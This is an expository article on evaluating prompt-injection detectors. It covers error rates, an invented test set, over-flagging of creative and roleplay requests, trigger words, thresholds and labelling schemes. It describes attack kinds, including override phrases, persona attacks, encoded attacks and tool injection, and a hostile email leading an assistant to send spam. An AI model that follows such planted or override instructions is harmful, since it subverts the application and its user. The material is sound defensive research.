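# Evaluating prompt-injection detectors: class imbalance and small-sample uncertainty in per-category results

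## Detectors, test sets and error rates

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that reads text before it reaches a large language model and labels it as an attack or not. Developers put detectors in front of chatbots, document tools and AI agents (systems in which a language model also takes actions, such as sending email). Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on a test set, a collection of prompts with known labels, and counting its errors. They often also break the results down by kind of attack, and some of the resulting rates are based on ten prompts or fewer. The conclusions a reader can draw from such a rate depend on what the test set contains and which errors the rate includes.

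### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A developer who builds an application on a language model writes standing instructions in advance, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to summarize whatever passage follows. When a request arrives, the application joins the system prompt to the incoming text and sends the model the combined string. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of such applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

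Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow instructions that the application or its user did not intend. It exploits the fact that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the application later reads for someone else. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors, gives the example of an email assistant that opens a hostile message and may then send spam without its owner's approval. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, has ranked prompt injection first on its list of language-model security risks for three years running, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*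 (2026) notes that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own safety rules. Jacob and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by its target, which is the model's safety training. It works just as well in a bare chat window with no application. Prompt injection subverts the purpose of an application and need not produce anything unsafe. For example, a planted line that makes a summarizer print one meaningless word is a successful injection.

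In practice, people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison treats the two as different things (Willison, 2024) and has complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, while OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. NIST lists jailbreaks among the attacks that a user makes directly, but also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt, so a single text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

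The definition of prompt injection determines which prompts in a test set count as attacks. Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's usage policy. Another team may label the same query an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of how detectors perform away from their training data, found that ProtectAI's widely available detector flagged 8% of the indirect injections in the study's corpus and none of the plainly harmful requests. Flagging only 8% of the injections is a failure under any definition, but flagging none of the harmful requests may not be, because an injection detector isn't meant to catch harmful requests that contain no injection.

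Even with an agreed definition, a prompt's wording does not always determine its label. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line that tells the reader to send the finished report to a given address. If the user asked an agent to summarize the document, the agent should treat that line as content to report on and not act on it. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command. A detector that sees only the document cannot tell these cases apart.

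### From text to verdict

Most detectors receive only the text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark that measures missed attacks and false alarms together, models the detector as a gateway that receives one string, stores nothing from earlier requests, and has no access to the language model's answers. The application blocks text that the detector flags and forwards the rest. An attack that is forwarded has evaded the detector but has not necessarily done harm, because the language model may still not follow it.

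An application's developer can run the detector on that application's traffic, or the company that hosts the model can run it on traffic from all its customers. Jacob and colleagues consider detection harder for the host, because it also handles ordinary chat, where users have little reason to attack themselves and nearly every flag would be a false positive.

In an invented example, a user of a story-writing application asks the model to speak as a retired smuggler and stay in character throughout. Before the model receives the prompt, the application passes it to a detector, which gives it a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean the text looks more like the attacks in the detector's training data. This prompt scores 0.62. The detector flags any prompt that scores at or above a threshold, here 0.5, so it labels this one an attack. The application blocks the request and the user gets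 a refusal. With a threshold of 0.7, the prompt would have gone through.

A score of 0.62 has no fixed meaning outside the detector that produced it. Shire and Kim trained the same detector architecture five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1 (a combined measure defined below) on a separate validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Overall performance barely changed, because the trained detectors gave few prompts an intermediate score. In one of the five runs, 62.8% of a set of harmless but attack-like prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between those values could change the verdict on about one prompt in twenty. The smuggler's score of 0.62 is therefore unusual, but it is useful for showing how a threshold works.

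The way evaluators choose a detector's threshold affects the figures they publish. Many use the default of 0.5. Others choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets its threshold so that the detector flags at most one of 100 harmless queries (1%), then tests on the remaining samples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of existing detectors, sets its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless prompts it uses to report results. The paper acknowledges that this favors the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives.

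### The four outcomes and the rates

Each prompt in a test set is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a missed attack |
| **Harmless prompt** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

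A missed attack exposes the application and its data, while a false alarm stops a legitimate user. Shire and Kim point out that a block at the gateway is final, unlike a model's own refusal, because the request never reaches the model, which might have handled it sensibly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that false alarms wear down trust in the safeguard.

If TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the number of prompts with each outcome, the standard rates are:

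- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags; other names for it are recall and true-positive rate (TPR)
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged prompts that are attacks
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

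Some evaluations, including *PVDetector*, report the false-negative rate (the share of attacks missed) instead of the detection rate. The two rates add up to 100%.

The detection rate is calculated from attacks only, and the FPR from harmless prompts only. Precision and F1 depend on both, so they shift when an evaluator changes the proportion of attacks in the test set, even if the detector itself is unchanged. F1 also leaves out true negatives.

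A detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate (FPR), because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a detector released by the company deepset flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless prompts. The same study tested a language model as a detector, using four wordings of its instructions. On one set of 10,054 prompts, the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11%, with an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, with an FPR of 18.9%. To compare detectors fairly, many researchers therefore hold the FPR constant. Jacob and colleagues set thresholds so that each detector flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Their own detector then caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors they tested, caught 9.4%.

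The false positive rate (FPR) depends on which harmless prompts the evaluator picked. Shire and Kim's strongest detector reached an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data, where it flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security, system prompts or similar topics taken from public collections. Over-defense is this tendency to flag harmless prompts because they resemble attacks. Hard-benign prompts are harmless prompts that share wording or structure with attacks.

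### A running example

The following test set and its results are invented. The set contains 480 harmless prompts and 120 attacks, and an imaginary detector runs on all 600 at a threshold fixed beforehand. The attacks fall into four categories, named and defined as in Shire and Kim's taxonomy. A direct override openly tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. An encoded attack hides its instructions in a scheme such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A roleplay attack uses a persona or a fictional scene to get around the model's instructions. A tool injection is contained in data passed between the model and an external program, such as a search service. The harmless prompts include 20 benign creative requests, which ask the model to write fiction, adopt a persona or act in character.

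| Group | Prompts | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 70 | 68 | 97.1% |
| Encoded attacks | 30 | 27 | 90.0% |
| Roleplay attacks | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Tool injections | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| **All attacks** | **120** | **110** | **91.7%** |
| Benign creative requests | 20 | 5 | 25.0% |
| Other harmless prompts | 460 | 7 | 1.5% |
| **All harmless prompts** | **480** | **12** | **2.5%** |

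The detector produces 110 true positives, 10 false negatives, 12 false positives and 468 true negatives. Its detection rate is 110/120, or 91.7%, and its FPR is 12/480, or 2.5%. It flags 122 prompts in all, so its precision is 110/122, or 90.2%, and its F1 is 220/242, or 0.91. The base rate, the share of all prompts that are attacks, is 120/600, or 20%.

The invented figures vary more between categories than some real results do. Both neural detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 95.8% of the attacks in each of their six categories, on test data drawn from the same sources as the training data. The invented detector appears weak on roleplay attacks, the kind of result that prompts an evaluator to warn about them.

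The table gives a detection rate for each attack category but no FPR, because an FPR needs harmless prompts in its denominator and an attack category contains none. The evaluator also cannot divide the 12 false alarms among the categories, because the detector labels each prompt only "attack" or "not an attack", without naming a category. Shire and Kim likewise treat the FPR as undefined on their attacks-only test set and the detection rate as undefined on their harmless-only one. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports a detection rate for each attack category and one FPR for the whole detector.

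An evaluator can approximate a false-positive rate for a category by testing harmless prompts of similar form. The 20 creative requests serve this purpose for roleplay, since they can look much like roleplay attacks. The detector flags 7 of 12 roleplay attacks but also 5 of the 20 harmless creative requests, ten times its overall FPR. Shire and Kim wrote 75 harmless fiction and roleplay prompts for the same purpose. For tool injection, one of the test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* contains 432 tool outputs with an injection and 585 without. The running example has no harmless tool outputs, so its perfect score on tool injection doesn't show how often the detector would block an ordinary one.

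The two most striking results are the detection rates of 58% on roleplay and 100% on tool injection, but both come from few prompts. The detector flagged seven of the twelve roleplay prompts. One more would have raised the rate to 67%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 50%. It flagged all eight tool-injection prompts, and a single miss would have lowered that rate to 87.5%. For direct overrides, a change of one prompt moves the rate by less than one and a half points. A security team reading these results might want to retrain the detector on roleplay attacks, or to stop worrying about tool injection. The question in this example is whether such small samples can justify either decision.

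## Why roleplay attacks resemble creative requests

In the running example, the detector flagged 7 of the 12 roleplay attacks and 5 of the 20 benign creative requests. Testing more prompts would make these rates more precise but not explain why the detector confuses the two groups. There are three likely causes. Roleplay attacks and creative requests share much of their wording. Whether a prompt is an attack may depend on something outside its text, such as the system prompt or the user's purpose. The detector's training data may also contain many attacks that use a persona but few harmless prompts that do.

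### Shared wording

A creative request usually gives the model a persona, sets a scene and asks the model to stay in character. A roleplay attack does the same, then uses the persona or scene as a reason for the model to drop its instructions. The two prompts can share most of their wording and may differ only in a single clause about what the character is free to do. Harmless requests can include a similar clause, because many fictional characters break rules.

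Shire and Kim measured how much this kind of wording affects a detector. Their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, has a main collection of 35,000 prompts for training, validation and ordinary testing, slightly more than half of them attacks. It also has five stress sets, each testing for one weakness. One contains 1,472 hard-benign prompts and no attacks. They took 872 of these prompts from public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, selecting ones about security, system prompts, model behavior and similar topics. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as harmless text can.

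They then marked any of the 872 prompts that contained a persona assignment such as "act as" or "pretend to be", a fictional or hypothetical frame such as "imagine you are", or a command to run something, such as a script. A keyword alone did not count. Two neural detectors they had trained on the main collection, DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, flagged the marked prompts far more often than the rest.

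| Detector | Share flagged, with the construction | Share flagged, without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| DistilBERT | 69.9% | 41.3% |

The gap could have come from the collections, since some contain more of these constructions than others. Shire and Kim repeated the comparison within one part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. DeBERTa flagged 62.7% of the marked prompts there and 38.3% of the rest. Across all 872 prompts, wording explained more of the over-defense than source did, but not all of it. False alarms had a correlation of 0.25 with the constructions after adjusting for source, and 0.17 with source after adjusting for the constructions.

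These figures do not give a false-positive rate for personas alone, because Shire and Kim counted persona, fictional and command constructions together, and the command prompts may have behaved differently. They did not publish the number of marked prompts, though the overall rates imply roughly 145 to 170. All of the prompts were also filtered to topics close to AI and security, so a request to play a retired smuggler is unlikely to be among them.

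The 75 harmless fiction and roleplay prompts are the closest match to creative requests. They form one of eight equal families in the part of the set that Shire and Kim wrote. The paper reports no separate rate for this family. DeBERTa flagged 48.1% of the 600 prompts across all eight families, which is consistent with flagging every prompt in this family and about 41% of the rest, or none in this family and about 55% of the rest.

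Shire and Kim also tested the effect of changing only a prompt's form. They added a prefix that looked like part of a system prompt to 333 hard-benign prompts, and DeBERTa flagged 91.8% of the results, compared with 38.3% of the full hard-benign set in its original form. It flagged 79.6% when they padded the prompts with surrounding text and 71.9% when they wrapped them in JSON, a common data format. The prefix result needs careful interpretation, because an official-looking opening can change what a borderline prompt means. But wrapping a harmless question in JSON does not turn it into an attack, and the detector still flagged most of the wrapped prompts.

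### Trigger words

Detectors can learn to react to single words as well as to constructions, because training favors any pattern that separates attacks from harmless prompts in the data. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, a detector can do well in training by giving that word a lot of weight and the rest of the sentence very little.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this shortcut. They ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers discarded words with no real link to prompt injection, leaving 113 trigger words. Li and Liu then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The set contains no attacks, so every flag is a false positive.

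None of the four open-source detectors that Li and Liu tested reached 60% accuracy on NotInject, so each flagged more than 40% of its harmless sentences. ProtectAI's detector, for example, labeled a programmer's question about ignoring a warning in their code as an attack. Li and Liu compare the 60% with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on this set. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, and Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, did well on NotInject but less well at catching attacks.

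A detector can learn the shortcut even when its training data includes many harmless prompts. Li and Liu trained their detector on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks, then gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token cannot be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and trained again. The final detector's average accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject was above 83%. Because the check covers only single tokens, it could easily miss a phrase such as "pretend to be", in which every word is common.

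By 2026 some systems made few errors on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight general safety classifiers on it. Granite Guardian made the most errors, flagging 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word, 6 of the 113 with two and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0, 1 and 4, respectively. ShieldGemma and Lek and colleagues' own classifier flagged none of the 339 sentences. The rising counts suggest that trigger words still had some effect on the weaker classifiers.

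These results don't show progress in prompt-injection detection. The eight classifiers are designed to detect harmful content, and a word like "ignore" isn't harmful, so it is less likely to trigger them. They may also miss the attacks. When Shire and Kim ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 on their ordinary test data, it caught only 42% of the injections. They also cite a warning from NotInject's creators that sentences built around chosen trigger words may understate over-defense on realistic prompts.

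General safety classifiers also rely on shortcuts, some of which affect how they handle fiction. Lek and colleagues gave several of them a request for someone's credit card details, a few words at a time, and tried a variant in which the owner was a fictional character. In the conventional classifiers, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the result, and moving it within the sentence could reverse that result. This illustration used three prompts, but it shows how one phrase can outweigh a fictional setting.

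Shire and Kim could examine the shortcuts directly in a third detector, a logistic regression, because it assigns a weight to each word and pair of words. Apart from very common words, the terms that pushed its score furthest toward "attack" included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". It scored a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to hijack the model's role at 0.85. A hand-written filter did even worse. Its patterns for persona phrases, overrides, encodings and requests for the system prompt matched 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data.

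### What the text leaves out

Suppose two applications receive the same smuggler prompt. One is built for writing stories, so the prompt is a legitimate request. The other is a bank's support assistant whose system prompt restricts the model to discussing accounts, so the prompt is an injection. A detector that reads only the user's text gives both cases the same score and therefore gets one of them wrong at any threshold.

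Chang and colleagues showed the same dependence on the user's task with their example of a document that contains a command. In their taxonomy of indirect injections, they also consider which sources the system trusts. In another example, an email contains a request for the recipient's agent to provide details of a stock market listing. The request may be legitimate if a colleague sent it, but it may be an injection if a stranger did. When a user types a roleplay attack directly, the system prompt is the main evidence of what the application is supposed to do.

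Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested whether a detector can use this kind of context in an application that retrieves documents to help a model answer a question. Rai fine-tuned a small language model to read the user's question together with the retrieved document and decide whether the document contained an attack. For the paper's "judgment-flip" test, a larger model generated 120 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair contain the same command, which is legitimate documentation in one and an attempt to hijack the assistant in the other. For instance, an instruction to delete earlier output belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news article.

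| System | Documents labeled correctly (of 240) | Pairs with both correct (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's fine-tuned model | 87.5% | 90 (75.0%) |
| ProtectAI's detector | 76.7% | 65 (54.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48.8% | 32 (26.7%) |
| Keyword filter | 58.8% | 21 (17.5%) |
| The same small model without fine-tuning | 52.9% | 14 (11.7%) |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 54.2% | 11 (9.2%) |

Counting pairs is stricter than counting documents. A detector that gave both documents in every pair the same label would get half of the documents right but none of the pairs, while labeling each document by coin toss would get a quarter of the pairs right. Prompt-Guard came close to giving every document the same label: on Rai's main test set, it caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless documents.

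The result does not quite support Rai's conclusions that a detector should take the user's question as input and that one without it cannot come close to a perfect score on these pairs. ProtectAI's detector never received the question, but it did receive the whole document, and the two documents in a pair differ in everything except the shared sentence. It got more than half of the pairs right from the documents alone.

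Rai's other tests also suggest that the document supplies most of the information. Removing the question lowered the fine-tuned model's detection rate on the main test set of 659 documents only from 99.4% to 98.7%, and raised its FPR from 2.6% to 3.8%. Replacing the question with an unrelated one raised the FPR to 8.5%. Rai did not report these results separately for the 120 pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 75% depended on the question. The same generator produced the training and test data, so the result may not carry over to documents from other sources.

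A similar test for roleplay would keep the persona request identical and change the system prompt. A detector given only the request would label both versions the same, so it could not classify both correctly. If it also received the system prompt, it could learn that a smuggler persona is appropriate in the story application but not at the bank. Knowing the source of the text would also help. A user of the story application has good reason to assign the model a persona, but there is usually no good reason for a web page retrieved by the application to do so.

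Earlier messages matter too, because a user can establish a character in one message and make the real request several messages later. Chang and colleagues describe indirect attacks split across several inputs, each of which can look harmless alone, and note that a defense may have to retain context between interactions to catch them. PIDS-Bench contains only single messages, so its results don't show how well detectors catch attacks spread across several.

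If a novelist and an attacker send the same prompt to the same application after the same conversation, a detector cannot tell them apart. Evaluators can avoid requiring it to do so by labeling prompts according to what they ask the model to do rather than why the sender wrote them, so that both prompts get the same label.

### Skewed training data

A detector can also overestimate how strongly a persona indicates an attack because of how its developers assembled the training data. Collections of attacks include many personas, since attackers use them often, while collections of harmless prompts may consist mostly of factual questions and everyday tasks. Suppose a training set contains 150 attacks with a persona and 10 harmless prompts with one. Attacks then make up 94% (150/160) of its persona prompts. If the application's real traffic has 50 harmless persona prompts for every persona attack,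 attacks make up 2% (1/51) of the persona prompts there.

Odds make it easier to follow what happens to a particular prompt. In the training data, the odds that a persona prompt is an attack are 150 to 10, or 15 to 1. In traffic they are 1 to 50. The remaining wording of the prompt then shifts the odds up or down. Suppose that the remaining wording of the smuggler prompt is nine times as common in harmless persona requests as in persona attacks, both in training and in traffic. Then

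- odds learned from the training data = 15 / 9 = 1.67 to 1, a probability of about 0.62
- odds in real traffic = (1/50) / 9 = 1 to 450, a probability of about 0.002

A detector that had learned the training data perfectly would therefore give this prompt a score of about 0.62 and block it, even though only about one such prompt in 450 is an attack. If the developers added 140 more harmless personas to the training set, the starting odds would be even and the score would fall to 0.1. Real neural detectors don't multiply odds this way, but training pushes their scores toward the proportions in the data.

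An overall balance between attacks and harmless prompts can hide this skew. If the 150 persona attacks belonged to a training set of 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless prompts, the set would look balanced, but the detector would still learn that a persona usually means an attack. About 15% of the 18,363 attacks in PIDS-Bench's main collection, or roughly 2,750, are roleplay attacks. Shire and Kim give no matching count of personas among the 16,637 harmless prompts, so we can't confirm or rule out this explanation for roleplay from their data.

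They tested the obvious remedy by adding 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data and retraining both neural detectors. On the 600 hard-benign prompts they had written, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% and DistilBERT's from 48.4% to 1.2%. F1 on ordinary test data barely changed.

On the 872 prompts from public collections, however, DeBERTa's FPR only went from 31.4% to 31.0%, and DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, which was not statistically significant across the five training runs. The added prompts closely resembled the 600 that Shire and Kim had written, and the detectors seem to have learned to recognize that kind in particular. Training with 100, 200 or 300 added prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference to the FPR on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts that resembled the public collections, which might have worked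 better.

This suggests that varied harmless training examples matter more than numerous ones for reducing false alarms on creative requests. Training on a few hundred harmless personas from a single template could bring the error rate on similar test prompts close to zero while the detector still blocked real users' stories. An evaluator who drew the test prompts from the same template would then wrongly report that the problem was solved.

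### Detection rates for roleplay attacks

Shire and Kim found high detection rates in all six of their attack categories, and their results show no sign that detectors miss roleplay attacks more often than other attacks, despite the resemblance to creative requests. Their test set contained up to 200 attacks from each category. Two of the categories, contextual manipulation and data exfiltration, do not appear in the running example. Contextual manipulation gives the model a false account of its situation without openly overriding its instructions, and data exfiltration tries to extract protected content.

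| Category | Attacks | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 200 | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Contextual manipulation | 200 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Roleplay | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Data exfiltration | 200 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Tool injection | 152 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Encoded attack | 145 | 99.9% | 100% |

Both detectors caught every roleplay attack in all five training runs. The lowest detection rates were for direct overrides, which sound like the easiest attacks to recognize.

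A detector that treated every persona as an attack would also achieve a perfect detection rate on roleplay. The harmless prompts in the same set would not expose this problem because they were mostly ordinary, and the two detectors flagged only 1.3% and 2.9% of them. In the hard-benign set, however, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts with persona, fictional or command constructions. It passed the other 40.9%, so it was not treating every persona as an attack, but its excellent detection rate came with many false positives on harmless prompts of this kind.

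The shared sources of the training and test attacks are one reason to expect high detection rates on this set, and the way Shire and Kim categorized attacks is another. They used text-matching rules, so an attack counted as roleplay only if it contained recognizable persona or fictional wording. A subtler attack that builds its fiction without the usual phrases could be put in another category, and a detector that relies on those phrases would be more likely to miss it.

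Reports that roleplay attacks work well against language models do not contradict these detection rates, because they measure how often the model complies, not how often a detector flags the attack. Suppose that 30 of 100 persona attacks get a forbidden answer from a model with no detector in front of it. A detector could still catch all 100 attacks or none of them. An evaluation that runs the detector and the model together mixes the two measurements, since an attack can fail either because the detector blocked it or because the model refused.

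The detector in the running example misses roleplay attacks and flags creative requests, so some harmless stories score higher than some real attacks.

### Moving the threshold

An operator might first respond to these results by changing the threshold. Suppose that lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the number of roleplay attacks caught from 7 to 9 of 12. The detector might then flag 8 of the 20 creative requests instead of 5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might reduce the false alarms to 3, but the detector would catch only 5 of the attacks. Changing the threshold doesn't change the order in which the detector ranks prompts, so if a harmless story ranks above an attack, no threshold can pass the story and block the attack.

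Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would keep F1 on ordinary test data at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for every training run of their three trained detectors, and none met both targets. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest false positive rate on the hard-benign prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the logistic regression. The 10% target was already lenient, since many operators would not accept one false alarm in ten on such prompts.

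They also rescaled the two neural detectors' scores to match observed frequencies more closely. This roughly halved the calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence score and how often it is right. DeBERTa's FPR on the full hard-benign set stayed at 38.3% because rescaling preserves the order of the prompts and this method leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

Setting a separate threshold for prompts with a persona is more promising. The skewed training set in the invented example inflates the scores of persona prompts in particular, so a higher threshold for them would correct part of the error without affecting other prompts. The operator would still have to trade missed roleplay attacks against blocked stories, but could choose the balance for persona prompts separately. Shire and Kim mention thresholds that depend on a prompt's structure as an untested possibility, and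 they warn that attackers control the structure of their own prompts and could add a persona to any attack to get more lenient treatment.

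## How prompts are assigned labels and categories

The detector in the running example caught 7 of 12 roleplay attacks, but an evaluator first had to decide which prompts belonged in that group. Many attacks fit more than one category, and some prompts that look like attacks may be harmless. If another evaluator sorted the same 600 prompts by different rules, the roleplay detection rate could change even if the detector stayed the same.

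### Three ways to sort the same prompt

An attacker might, in one prompt, ask the model to speak as a retired smuggler and to disregard its system prompt. The attacker's prompt then contains both a persona and an override.

Shire and Kim apply their text-matching rules in a fixed order: direct override, roleplay, data exfiltration, contextual manipulation, encoded attack and tool injection. Each prompt goes into the first category it matches. The smuggler prompt therefore counts as a direct override, and the roleplay category contains only personas and fictional scenes with no recognizable override.

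The order has a large effect because the six categories describe different aspects of an attack. Data exfiltration is an aim, tool injection is a route into the model, and roleplay is a way of wording the request. An attacker could plant a persona in a search result to extract a system prompt, and the matcher would label that attack only as roleplay.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, propose PIAtlas, a taxonomy of six classes that describe only how the attacker constructs the text. Annotators test each prompt for every class without guessing the sender's intent, and a prompt can get several labels. Scenario framing includes personas given to the model, simulations, games and fictional worlds. Structural spoofing includes fake role tags, which make text look like a message from the system, so a persona inside such a tag gets both labels. A sender who claims to be someone's boss is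 using social engineering. Annotators decode hidden text before they apply the other tests, so a persona written in Base64 counts as both obfuscation and scenario framing.

PIAtlas gives the smuggler prompt two labels, scenario framing and instruction manipulation. Instruction manipulation includes overrides, but it also covers plain commands, which nearly every injection contains. A persona attack without an override therefore gets the same two labels. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and 99.2% of them fall into instruction manipulation, so the detection rate for this class would be almost the same as the overall rate. Separating overrides from plain commands requires the next level of the taxonomy, which has 34 techniques.

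Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) arrange jailbreak techniques in a three-level hierarchy with seven families at the top in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They used it to label 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which students tried to get a language model to break its rules. The smuggler persona falls under Role Play, in the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios, and the override falls under Context Ignoring, in the family of goal-conflicting attacks. Most conversations have several labels, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296.

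| Procedure | Persona with an override | Persona without an override |
|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim's rule matcher | direct override | roleplay |
| PIAtlas classes | scenario framing, instruction manipulation | scenario framing, instruction manipulation |
| Giarrusso and colleagues' hierarchy | Role Play, Context Ignoring | Role Play |

Suppose 10 of the 70 direct overrides in the running example also assign a persona, and the detector flags all 10. If the evaluator allows several labels per prompt, these prompts also count as roleplay, and the roleplay detection rate rises from 7 of 12 (58.3%) to 17 of 22 (77.3%). If the evaluator keeps one category per prompt but tests for roleplay first, the roleplay rate is again 77.3%, and the rate for direct overrides falls slightly, from 68 of 70 (97.1%) to 58 of 60 (96.7%). The overall rate stays at 110 of 120.

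The same caution applies to the perfect roleplay score in PIDS-Bench. Because of the matcher's order, some of the direct overrides that Shire and Kim's detectors missed may have been persona attacks.

The schemes also differ on which prompts without an override count as roleplay. PIAtlas classifies a false claim that the model is now in developer mode as scenario framing, but Giarrusso and colleagues put it under privilege escalation, a separate family. They group a harmful request disguised as academic research with impersonation and fiction, while PIAtlas treats it as social engineering because its stated purpose is a real-world one. Which prompts count also depends on the level of the hierarchy. Giarrusso and colleagues' family of impersonation and fictional scenarios covers 696 conversations. Within combined attacks, they counted Role Play 331 times, and in 240 of those the model had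 to play another AI. An evaluator could calculate a "roleplay" detection rate from any of these groups.

Some data sets have no category for personas. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) had a language model label emails from a public attack contest. The model recorded whether each email was an attack, a reason, and one of three strategies: direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering. When Damianakis and Psounis labeled a sample of 4,000 templates from the contest, they found scenario framing in roughly 160 (4%). Nobody could calculate a detection rate for those attacks from the three original strategies.

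### Agreement between annotators

A rule matcher always gives the same prompt the same category, but the category can still be wrong. A common check is to have two people label a sample independently and see how often they agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts their agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts that both annotators labeled the same way, and p_e is the share expected by chance. p_e is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two annotators' overall proportions for that label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

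In Shire and Kim's audit of attack categories, two graduate annotators labeled 150 attacks. They agreed on 80.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.758, which implies a chance agreement of about 20%. This shows that people can apply the definitions fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the matcher follows them. The single kappa covers all six categories, so it also doesn't show which ones the 29 disagreements involved. If many of them involved roleplay, that category is less reliable than 0.758 suggests.

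Shire and Kim also audited 200 of the hard-benign prompts. The first author labeled them, and a second annotator then labeled them without seeing those labels or any detector's verdicts. The two agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases (kappa 0.85). They agreed on whether it was "security-adjacent", meaning that it discussed security or AI topics, in 75.5% of cases (kappa 0.53).

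Kappa was only 0.85 on the first question, despite 99.5% raw agreement, because almost every prompt was harmless. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and two annotators who label nearly everything harmless will agree nearly every time by chance. The first author marked three prompts as not clearly harmless, and the published kappa is consistent with a second annotator marking the same three and one more. The table compares this result with two invented ones that also have a single disagreement.

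| Prompts that both marked as not harmless | Prompts that only one marked | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99.5% | 96.6% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0 |

In the last row, one annotator marked no prompts as harmful, so the sample gives no evidence that the two annotators would recognize the same harmful prompt. The kappa of 0 does not mean that the labels are poor. Readers need the counts as well as the kappa to tell whether the labels are poor or too few prompts were marked to measure agreement.

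The kappa of 0.53 also arose because the first author used a broader definition of "security-adjacent" than the second annotator, so most of their 49 disagreements went in the same direction. The first author marked 129 prompts as security-adjacent, and the published figures imply that the second annotator marked between 80 and 90. A false-positive rate for security-adjacent prompts alone would depend heavily on whose labels the evaluator used. That choice would not affect the rate for the whole hard-benign set, which depends only on whether the prompts are harmless.

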